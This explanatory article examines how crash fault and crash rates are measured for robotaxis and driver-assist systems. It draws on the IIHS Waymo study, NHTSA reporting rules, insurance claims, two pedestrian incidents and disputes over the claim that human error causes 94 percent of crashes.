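The jury divided the blame much as participants did in experiments on shared control. When a machine steered and a person monitored, participants in the two-driver study rated the person at 73 and the machine at 57, which would be 56 and 44 percent if the ratings were shares of one total. The jury was somewhat harder on the driver, who had done more wrong than the monitor in the study's story. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would absolve manufacturers, but this one did not, and the punitive damages cost Tesla far more than its third of the compensation. One verdict cannot show what juries generally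 do, and these jurors had heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's decisions, while the study participants had read only a short story about a crash.

In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

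## How self-driving car crash records handle fault

A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver, so anyone assigning blame for its crashes has to divide it between the car and everyone else on the road. That division matters most when people count crashes to judge a fleet's safety, because the same fleet can look excellent or merely good depending on whether the count includes crashes that others caused.

### Every crash, or only the crashes a car mainly caused

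The simplest measure is crash involvement, which counts every crash a vehicle is in, whoever was at fault. The alternative counts only crashes in which the vehicle was the primary contributor, meaning researchers reading the report judged that its behaviour did most to cause the crash.

In a hypothetical example, two fleets each drive 10 million miles. Fleet A has 20 crashes and is the primary contributor in 2 of them. Fleet B has 12 crashes and is the primary contributor in 4. Fleet B looks safer by total crashes, but Fleet A looks safer if only crashes where the fleet was the primary contributor count. To tell which is safer, we would need to know why other people caused 18 of Fleet A's crashes. Fleet A's cars may drive in a busier city, or they may stop so abruptly that the drivers behind cannot react.

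Counts of crash involvement include crashes that no driver could have avoided, such as when somebody runs into a car waiting at a red light. This happens to human drivers too, so comparing them with self-driving cars is fair if both groups drive in similar places.

Counting only crashes in which the self-driving car was the primary contributor leaves out those caused mainly by other people, but it also ignores the car's skill at avoiding such crashes. A good driver who sees someone about to run a red light waits, and so avoids a crash that would have been the other person's fault. A robotaxi that never did this would crash more often, but none of the extra crashes would count against it.

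Either score has to be compared with the right human figure. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, gives an example on its safety data page. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver look more than 70 percent worse.

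### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison. It used the reports that companies have had to send NHTSA since 2021 under the Standing General Order. NHTSA wanted these reports mainly to find defects. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, however slight, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported.

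The researchers had 1,692 reports covering July 2021 to December 2024, but many described the same event. For instance, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise each reported every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded 239 because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or no real crash had happened, as when a parking gate came down on the car. They excluded two more that had no usable description, which left 736 crashes.

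They then asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To be cautious, they included the maybes, which gave 159 possibly police-reportable crashes, or 22 percent. The automated vehicle was the primary contributor in 14 of the 159 and possibly in 9 more, for a total of up to 23.

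Only Waymo publishes how far its cars drive, so the researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo. Its cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 possibly police-reportable crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate.

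| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89% lower) |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower (41% to 74% lower) |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower (60% to 94% lower) |
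| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. The interval for all crashes is far from zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain Waymo's lower rate. The interval for cyclists is based on only three crashes and is so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it.

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on discarding minor crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample, or 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Discarding most of them is reasonable, because few people call the police about a scratched bumper. Waymo would match the human rate only if the researchers were wrong about 139 of the 308 crashes they discarded. They may well have kept too many. Counting only the 25 crashes they were sure about would put Waymo's rate at 0.50 per million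 miles, 88 percent below the human rate.

The Waymo and human figures are less well matched by location. Waymo's cars in the San Francisco area mostly stayed in the city, while the human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo points out that dense areas generally have higher crash rates, so the human figure may be too low for the streets its cars used. This could partly explain why Waymo's crash rate was only 35 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher, but it had only two crashes there.

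### How far to trust the judgements about fault

Waymo's car was the primary contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes, possibly in 5 more, and not in the other 54. The 5 crashes over 50 million miles work out to 0.1 per million miles. Comparing that with the human rate of 4.06 would wrongly suggest that Waymo is about 98 percent safer, because the human rate includes all the crashes that other people caused. Teoh and colleagues did not judge who contributed most to the human drivers' crashes, so the study has no matching figure.

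The data allow a rough comparison between human drivers and Waymo. A collision between two human drivers counts as one crash involvement for each. If one of the two always contributed more, human drivers were the primary contributor in half of their involvements in two-vehicle crashes, or 1.41 per million miles. Including single-vehicle crashes and those with three or more vehicles would raise this rate. Waymo's rate, which covers all types of crashes, is between 0.1 and 0.2 per million miles.

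Even if Waymo's cars had been the primary contributor in all 64 crashes, their rate of 1.28 would still be below 1.41. So mistakes in judging fault could change the size of Waymo's advantage but are very unlikely to reverse it.

There is reason to expect such mistakes because the companies wrote the accounts that the researchers read. Nearly all of the accounts had passages removed, and some were blank. A company has little reason to volunteer that its car braked for a plastic bag just before somebody ran into it. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each judgement, and all three discussed the remaining cases. This process can catch one researcher's careless reading, but it can't correct for information missing from the accounts.

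The researchers also knew which vehicle was automated. In experiments, people are more likely to ask what an automated car could have done differently, so the researchers could have been harder on Waymo. Naming one primary contributor also hides any contribution from the other vehicle, as the one-reason rule does in NHTSA's crash survey.

### When another driver hits the robotaxi from behind

In a rear-end crash, people usually blame the driver behind, who should have left enough room to stop. Early studies by the transport researcher Noah Goodall found that other drivers hit automated cars from behind unusually often. If we looked only at fault, we would attribute this to bad human drivers and not to the automated cars.

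In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 15 rear-end crashes with one other vehicle. They hit the vehicle ahead in 2 and were hit from behind in 13, or 87 percent. For human drivers the share is 50 percent, because each such crash has one driver in front and one behind.

The 87 percent makes Waymo's cars look like magnets for other people's bumpers, but the rates per mile do not support this:

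| Rear-end crashes between two vehicles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the car ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| The car behind ran into it | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |

Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars less often than they ran into each other. In rear-end crashes, Waymo's car was usually the one in front because it so rarely hit anyone. The 40 percent difference is based on only 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes no difference, so it could be partly or wholly due to chance. Goodall's finding may still have been right, since it concerned earlier cars.

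A self-driving car can help cause a crash in which another vehicle hits it. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues counted 53 possibly police-reportable rear-end crashes. The automated vehicle ran into another vehicle in only 3 of these, but it was the primary contributor, or possibly so, in 7. In at least 4 crashes, then, the researchers thought the automated vehicle might have done most to cause the crash even though it had not run into anyone.

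By Hauer's definition of a cause, if making robotaxis brake more smoothly would mean fewer drivers running into them, then abrupt braking is a cause of those crashes, even if every driver behind was following too closely. Such a change would reduce the number of crashes involving robotaxis, but it might not change the number in which the robotaxi was judged the primary contributor, because researchers had attributed the rear-end crashes to the drivers behind.

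Rear-end crashes are again the weak spot in Waymo's newer data, which include many more crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance on surface streets would have had 404 injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections, while its cars had 15. For rear-end injury crashes, the estimate was 169 and its cars had 88. That 48 percent reduction is the smallest for any kind of injury crash Waymo lists, and rear-end crashes now make up about half of its injury crashes.

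Rear-end crashes would fall by about half if Waymo's cars almost never hit the car ahead and other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind as often as they hit anyone else's. The reduction of roughly half therefore suggests that Waymo's cars probably do not provoke rear-end crashes more than the average driver does. But the average includes people who brake late because they were looking at a phone, so a car that constantly monitors the road could be expected to be hit less often. Testing this would require comparing how hard Waymo's cars and human drivers brake on the same streets just before they are hit from behind.

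### What companies have to report since 2025

NHTSA changed its reporting rules in June 2025, and under the new rules, whether a company must report a minor crash can depend on whether its vehicle hit something or was hit. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report within five days any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For Level 4 vehicles, the five-day rule also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes of Level 4 vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company must report the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

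Minor crashes in which someone else hits a stationary robotaxi are therefore mostly missing from the record. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice that keeps these rules in place, says this was intentional because reports of minor bumps seldom led to an investigation. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, but it expects to learn of the serious cases anyway. This approach makes sense for finding defects, but it is less helpful for studying whether robotaxis stop in odd places, since minor bumps are the most common sign of such stops.

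The change can also distort trends. In the IIHS sample, the automated vehicle struck something in 68 of 736 crashes, or 9 percent. If companies had reported only crashes that were police-reportable or in which their vehicle struck something, the same 68 would have been a third of 205 crashes. A journalist comparing crashes from before and after the change could conclude that robotaxis had started hitting things far more often, although their driving had not changed.

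Some minor injuries may also go unreported. As the order is worded, a company need not report a crash in which a driver bumps a stopped robotaxi, does less than $1,000 of damage and gives a passenger a sore neck that doesn't require a trip to hospital. Such crashes are probably rare, because the sensors are expensive to repair, but in all of them somebody would have hit the robotaxi. The IIHS data end in 2024, so the change does not affect that study.

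Companies can still ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential, which is the part researchers most need to judge fault. They must report crashes but not miles driven. When NHTSA announced the change, Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised it for not addressing underreporting by companies. But companies have a strong reason to comply, since NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The order lasts three years, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

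### Insurance claims as a measure of fault

Waymo does not publish fault for its crashes because it considers fault a legal question. Instead, it cites studies of liability claims. Liability insurers pay when the insured party is at fault, so the number of claims per mile is a rough measure of fault. This number can also be compared with the rate for human drivers, whose insurers handle the same kind of claims.

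The reinsurance company Swiss Re carried out these studies with Waymo. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A larger study covered about 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. Newer cars have better safety equipment, so the researchers also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims.

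The reductions in claims are larger than the 68 percent reduction in crash involvement from IIHS, as one would expect if other people caused most of Waymo's remaining crashes. The rough calculation from the IIHS data gives a reduction similar to those in claims. Waymo had at most 0.2 primary-contributor crashes per million miles, at least 86 percent fewer than the 1.41 or more for human drivers.

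Claims are still an imperfect measure. Waymo took part in the research. People may also be quicker to claim against a rich company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo look worse. More importantly, claims follow the law, so if the law holds the driver behind responsible for a rear-end crash, a robotaxi that brakes for no reason may cause many crashes but lead to few claims against its operator.

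### Waymo's latest figures

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with its estimate for human drivers over the same distance. It counts 82 percent fewer crashes with an injury, 82 percent fewer in which an airbag inflated, 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

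The reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as in the IIHS study, but the rates behind it are very different:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, up to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's count for its cars is higher partly because it includes every alleged injury, while IIHS left out crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. Waymo's figure for human drivers is higher because the company gives more weight to the dense areas where its cars mostly drive. It also raises the human figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers do not report. Without that allowance, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 percent.

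These choices matter more for absolute numbers than for percentages. In a September 2026 post, Waymo stated that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That figure is the estimated number of injury crashes avoided, counting one person per crash. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, it would be about 510. The allowance is reasonable because people do leave crashes unreported, but it comes from national data and may not fit these five metropolitan areas.

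Empty cars also lower the injury count. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, and 25 of those 31 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 with people on board. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes, which is a good answer to the suggestion that empty seats explain most of the reduction. Avoiding injuries because the car was empty is also a real benefit, unless the empty trips add to traffic.

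Deaths are too rare for Waymo to report a separate comparison yet. IIHS found no fatal crashes in its sample, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles.

### Two pedestrians

A count of the primary contributors to crashes can leave out harm done by a self-driving car. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The human driver plainly did most to cause the collision, so such a count would probably leave out Cruise's car. But Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging likely injured her further. A careful human driver might not have avoided hitting her, but would probably have stopped and checked where she was before driving on.

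Cruise withdrew its driverless cars that month. NHTSA later settled with the company over its failure to report the crash fully. Anyone judging the robotaxi's role from an incomplete account would have missed the worst thing it did. This is the strongest reason to be wary of judging fault from companies' own reports.

The other collision happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody on board hit a 9-year-old girl near her school at drop-off time. She had minor injuries. According to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), the car was moving at less than 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo said its car braked hard from about 17 mph and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

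If both speeds are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the modelled human driver's car would have had. The modelled driver is sober and already looking at the danger, a much higher standard than the average driver Waymo uses for its crash rates. But the comparison appears to start when the child came into view, with the human driver also doing 17 mph, so it tests how quickly the car reacted, not whether it should have been going more slowly.

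If the car had been going 15 mph instead of 17, the braking that slowed it to 6 mph would have brought it to a complete stop in the same distance. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and 17² minus 6² is 253, while 15² is 225. The calculation uses rounded speeds and assumes equally hard braking from the same point, but by this estimate the approach speed mattered at least as much as the reaction.

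According to preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car hit the girl where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The car was well within the limit, but 15 mph is a natural comparison because the zone was so close and the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

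NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a defect investigation five days after the crash, describes a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. After reviewing video from cameras at the school and on the self-driving car, the NTSB reported instead that five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign, and that the girl got out of the last one and crossed between it and the SUV in front. A line of vehicles outside a school at 8:30 in the morning is a clearer warning that a child may step out than a single parked SUV, so the difference matters for judging how cautious the car should have been.

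NHTSA is investigating the Waymo crash, including whether the car was careful enough for the time and place. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its facts in March. Nevertheless, Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) stated that a federal report had concluded the robotaxi did not behave recklessly. The NTSB's summary contains no such conclusion, though readers could easily mistake its list of facts, which includes no violation, for a finding of no fault.

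Human drivers may well have done worse. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, an academic who studies automated vehicles argues that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, while many people do not, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. But NHTSA is asking how a careful driver should behave outside a school, so the car could do better than most people and still fall short of the agency's standard.

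Crash counts and fault counts both leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reports that Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin after several attempts to fix the problem. A robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped bus when no child is crossing adds nothing to the company's crash involvements, primary-contributor crashes or insurance claims.

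## What the human error figure predicts about self-driving cars

Nobody could measure a robotaxi fleet's crash rate until the fleet had driven millions of miles. Before then, the main argument that self-driving cars would save lives was that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes, so removing drivers should prevent about 94 percent of them. Officials rarely stated that conclusion outright, but they often quoted the figure for driver-caused crashes while promoting automated vehicles.

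### How a survey code became a promise

When NHTSA published the figure in 2015, it warned against interpreting the critical reason as the cause of a crash. A year later, its administrator presented a federal policy on automated vehicles and said that 94 percent of crashes "are caused by a human choice or error", according to ISHN's *Safety of automated vehicles gets government attention*.

In her foreword to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, Elaine Chao, who became US Transportation Secretary in 2017, called human error the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes and wrote that automation could save lives by addressing their "root cause". But the survey's researchers had recorded the immediate reason for each crash, not its root cause, and had sampled crashes that led to an ambulance call and a towed car, not fatal crashes in particular.

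In December 2018, NHTSA made the same argument on its website, in *Automated Vehicles for Safety*. It called it a "critical and tragic fact" that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error, and said automated vehicles could remove that error "from the crash equation". State agencies copied the claim. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) lists examples from Ohio, Utah and Iowa, and from the national association of state transport departments. Iowa's director of traffic and safety replied that his agency was only "generalizing the results" of the survey.

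Company executives concluded that delaying or discouraging the use of self-driving cars leads to avoidable deaths. Popular Science's *Driverless car proponents love this stat. Too bad it’s a wreck*, an excerpt from a 2019 book by Dan Albert, collects several of their statements. Anthony Levandowski, who had led self-driving projects at Google and Uber, said that more people die every year that the technology is late. Elon Musk told reporters that they were "killing people" if a negative article dissuaded someone from using an autonomous vehicle, and claimed that Tesla's Autopilot could prevent about half of the world's road deaths. But Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise, so an argument for removing drivers would not apply to it even if it were sound.

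Albert also asked NHTSA's press office how assigning the critical reason to drivers differs from claiming that they cause 94 percent of crashes. He writes that its representative could not explain the difference after several emails and half an hour on the phone.

### Homendy's objection

In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, the chair of the NTSB, told the Associated Press that the Transportation Department should stop using the 94 percent figure. Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that she called it dangerous because it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", including the department itself. The department was about to adopt the Safe System approach, which shares out responsibility, and she thought keeping the figure on its website would contradict that.

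NHTSA promised to change the wording and removed the figure within days, according to *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Streetsblog's interview with Homendy. NHTSA now says that higher levels of automation take the human driver out of the "chain of events" behind a crash. That is true by definition of a car with no driver, but the new wording gives no estimate of how many crashes would disappear, and readers who remember the old figure can easily use it as one.

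When the interviewer asked Homendy what share of crashes people cause, she accepted that road users' decisions matter but said "it ain't 94 percent", and gave no other number. Vice called the statistic "made up". Both claims go too far. The survey's researchers did assign the critical reason to drivers in 94 percent of crashes, and the Indiana team had found human causes almost as often. Homendy's criticism of how people use the number is stronger. She said that makers of automated vehicles took it from NHTSA's page as proof that their cars would fix the problem, and that it lets planners, engineers and regulators avoid responsibility.

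### Who still uses the figure

People in Washington still cite the figure, usually as "over 90 percent". In January 2026 Finch Fulton, a former Transportation Department official who had served under Chao, used it before a House subcommittee to support the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that would set national rules for automated vehicles. *Written Testimony of Finch Fulton* (Fulton, 2026) describes human error as the "final critical factor" in over 90 percent of crashes and adds that it is not the only reason for them. This is close to what NHTSA found, although Fulton also tied the figure to deaths.

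Others leave out the caveat. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026), which supports the same bill, states that human error causes over 90 percent of collisions and invites readers to imagine a law that saves more than 30,000 American lives a year. NHTSA's early estimate for 2025 is 36,640 deaths, so such a law would have to prevent more than four in five of them. Even if the technology were good enough to do that, self-driving cars would first have to replace almost every human driver.

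The industry's lobby group now makes the argument with other numbers. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2026) told a Senate committee that automated vehicles improve safety by "removing human error from the equation". He cited a NHTSA study in which over 55 percent of people injured or killed on the roads tested positive for alcohol or another drug. That group includes passengers and pedestrians, and a positive test does not prove impairment. Farrah also cited Waymo's crash rates, which are better evidence because they measure how automated cars drive.

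Slotkin (2026) reports in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that Waymo's cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers. This figure is unrelated to NHTSA's 94 percent, although a reader could easily take one as confirming the other.

### What goes wrong in the inference

If a driver's mistake is a but-for cause of a crash, a car that doesn't make the mistake avoids the crash, even if the road was also bad. A robotaxi with the 25 mph limit stored in its map would probably have slowed down in Zipper's town despite the half-hidden sign. So critics' common objection that crashes have several causes does not by itself refute the promise of self-driving cars. It does refute the idea that only a new kind of driver could have prevented the collision, since narrower lanes might have prevented it too.

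The human error figure does not show that self-driving cars would prevent that share of crashes, because a crash might still have happened without its critical reason. When a pickup slid on a curve in the rain on worn tyres, the critical reason was that the driver was going too fast for the conditions. Software would also have had to choose a speed on that curve, and whether it crashed would depend on that choice.

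Drivers also prevent crashes. Daniel Blower, a researcher who worked on truck crash data, told Albert that the driver is the last thing in the system "that can do anything to avoid the crash". Albert adds that drivers pass through badly designed intersections every day without incident, so they must routinely make up for the design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intersection puts drivers in danger 10,000 times a year. They crash 10 times, and researchers assign all 10 crashes to driver error. Software that never makes any of those 10 mistakes but fails in one of every 500 dangerous situations would crash 20 times, doubling the number of crashes even though it removed all of the human error.

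For example, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times between April 11 and May 18, 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, describes six cases in Phoenix where cars drove past ramp closure signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in one day. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and by June 29 had updated all those in driverless use. Nobody was hurt and no car crashed, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*.

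Human drivers also enter construction zones by mistake, but seven of them would not do so in one day because of the same flaw. *Skeptic* argues that shared software is also an advantage, because one update can correct thousands of cars, while a person who makes a mistake may learn nothing from it. But an update can also make a whole fleet worse overnight, so Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks companies should restart their safety statistics after major updates. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports his view and describes other failures, such as cars driving into flood water and through a police stop.

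The people around a self-driving car also keep making mistakes. If perfect self-driving cars replaced one car in ten, they would remove the errors of the drivers they replaced, preventing about 9 percent of crashes (a tenth of 94 percent). They might avoid a few more by reacting well to other people's errors. Preventing the full 94 percent would require replacing every driver with software that never fails.

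Finally, people may travel more if they don't have to drive. Zipper calculates that if automated cars were 20 percent safer per mile but increased total driving by 30 percent, crashes would rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). This objection is strong only if the cars are just slightly safer. If they had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, as Waymo's did in the IIHS study, driving would have to more than triple before total crashes rose.

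### A third of crashes, or 72 percent

In 2020 IIHS researchers returned to the same national survey to estimate how many of its crashes automation would prevent. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, sorted the driver-related factors in more than 5,000 crashes into five kinds:

| Kind of factor | Examples | Share of crashes |
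|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other kind | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Steering too far, a wrong evasive manoeuvre | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's next move | 17% |

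The shares add up to 114 percent because a crash could involve several kinds of factor. The researchers then imagined that every vehicle was self-driving, with perfect sensors and software that never malfunctioned, but otherwise made the same choices as people. Such cars would prevent the crashes in the top two rows, or 33 percent, but the other 67 percent could still happen.

This estimate is cautious because it counts crashes in which the driver was both distracted and speeding as ones that could still happen, although an attentive driver might have avoided some of them even at that speed. But it also assumes perfect sensors, which makes it generous. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people and robots work together, told Transport Topics that even a third gave the technology too much credit.

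The industry objected to the assumption about choices. PAVE (2020), a coalition of self-driving companies and advocacy groups, pointed out that companies can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws, and that the study linked those behaviours to 38 percent of crashes. Adding those crashes would raise the estimate to 72 percent, but this is right only if obeying the law would have prevented all of them, whatever else the driver did wrong. PAVE also wrote that the study was about preventing road deaths, when it was about crashes. Chao had made the same mistake with the 94 percent figure.

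The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Claims Journal's *Institute Says Self-Driving Cars Could Prevent Only a Third of U.S. Crashes* (2020) reports that Jessica Cicchino, one of the study's three authors, said the study aimed to show that self-driving cars "won't deliver massive safety benefits" unless designers dealt with these other errors. Her team was warning about one way of building the cars, and PAVE replied that its members would not build them that way. Whether they keep that promise depends partly on customers. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) points out that passengers may prefer a faster ride to a safer one. The crash data cannot show which of these a company will choose to provide.

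### The forecasts and Waymo's record

The measured reduction lies between the forecasts:

| Source | Fewer crashes | What it assumes or covers |
|---|---|---|
| The 94 percent argument | 94% | Software replaces every driver and never fails |
| Mueller and colleagues | 33% | Software replaces every driver, sees perfectly and decides as people do |
| PAVE | 72% | The same, but the cars never speed or break the law |
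| Teoh and colleagues, measured | 68% | Waymo's cars on city streets, among human drivers |

All three forecasts describe a world in which every car drives itself, but Waymo's cars shared the streets with people, who were the primary contributors to most of the crashes. Waymo's results therefore don't establish that PAVE was nearly right or that IIHS was wrong. The 33 percent figure also applies only to cars that make decisions as people do. Waymo's larger reduction suggests that its cars decide differently, which is what Mueller and her colleagues had asked designers to aim for.

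The 68 percent figure can't confirm or refute the 94 percent figure. The 94 percent is the share of past crashes in which a driver made the last error, while the 68 percent measures how well one company's software drives. Even if drivers made the last error in every crash, bad software could still crash more often than they do. And if they made it in only half of crashes, good software could still prevent 68 percent by also coping with bad roads.

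The result also covers only one company, whose cars use detailed maps and did not use freeways at the time, and Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the driverless vehicles they studied. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of automated vehicles' safety. IIHS published an independent analysis in July, which answers part of his complaint. But it used the companies' own accounts of their crashes, and Liu also wants controlled experiments that account for weather and road conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) found no consensus on how to evaluate these cars.

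TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or on the phone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such drivers account for a tenth of the miles and 40 percent of the crashes. Everyone else would have about 2.7 crashes per million miles instead of 4.06, and Waymo's advantage over them would shrink from 68 to 53 percent. A city trying to reduce crashes should still compare Waymo with the average driver, since drunk drivers are on its streets too, but a sober, careful person deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive should use the comparison that excludes impaired and distracted drivers.

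Chao's promise was about deaths, where the evidence is thinnest. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, calculated a death rate from these figures that was higher than the American average. At the 2024 national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 1.5 deaths over that distance, so two could easily be due to chance. The comparison also mixes deaths with cars involved in fatal crashes. When two cars collide and one person dies, that adds one death to the national total, but both cars have been in a fatal crash. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

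### Safer cars or safer streets

Many road safety advocates worry more about the arithmetic's effect on public policy than about the arithmetic itself. Leah Shahum, director of the Vision Zero Network, told Streetsblog in 2020 that the 94 percent myth keeps communities from adopting better street design and "is literally killing people". Advocates warned Congress that automated vehicles could divert resources from proven solutions such as road design, according to Streetsblog's *Advocates Call On Congress to Put the Brakes On Reckless Autonomous Vehicle* (2023). Zipper lists cheaper measures, including narrower lanes, speed cameras and devices that stop a car from exceeding the limit. He expects politicians who dislike such measures to postpone them and wait for the technology.

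There is better evidence that these measures work than that automation crowds them out. Zipper cites Helsinki and Oslo, which had no robotaxis and each went a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist being killed. Their leaders credited changes such as lower speed limits, wider pavements and stricter enforcement. Zipper also predicts that automation will be used as an excuse to delay such changes, but he gives no example of a city that has done so. In 2020, Ohio's transport department promoted automated vehicles with the 94 percent figure while also helping Columbus and Cleveland with Vision Zero. Its spokesman still told Streetsblog that engineering solutions are "meaningless if drivers don't pay attention". Advocates fear this belief, and it is wrong about central barriers, which are most useful when a driver is not paying attention.

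Supporters of automation complain of a double standard. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, responded to the IIHS study in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (July 2026), writing that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless "while quietly accepting" more than 36,000 deaths a year with human drivers. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, gives the example of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when stalled Waymo cars blocked intersections and made the news, although none crashed. The crashes that kill about 115 Americans on an average day did not make the news.

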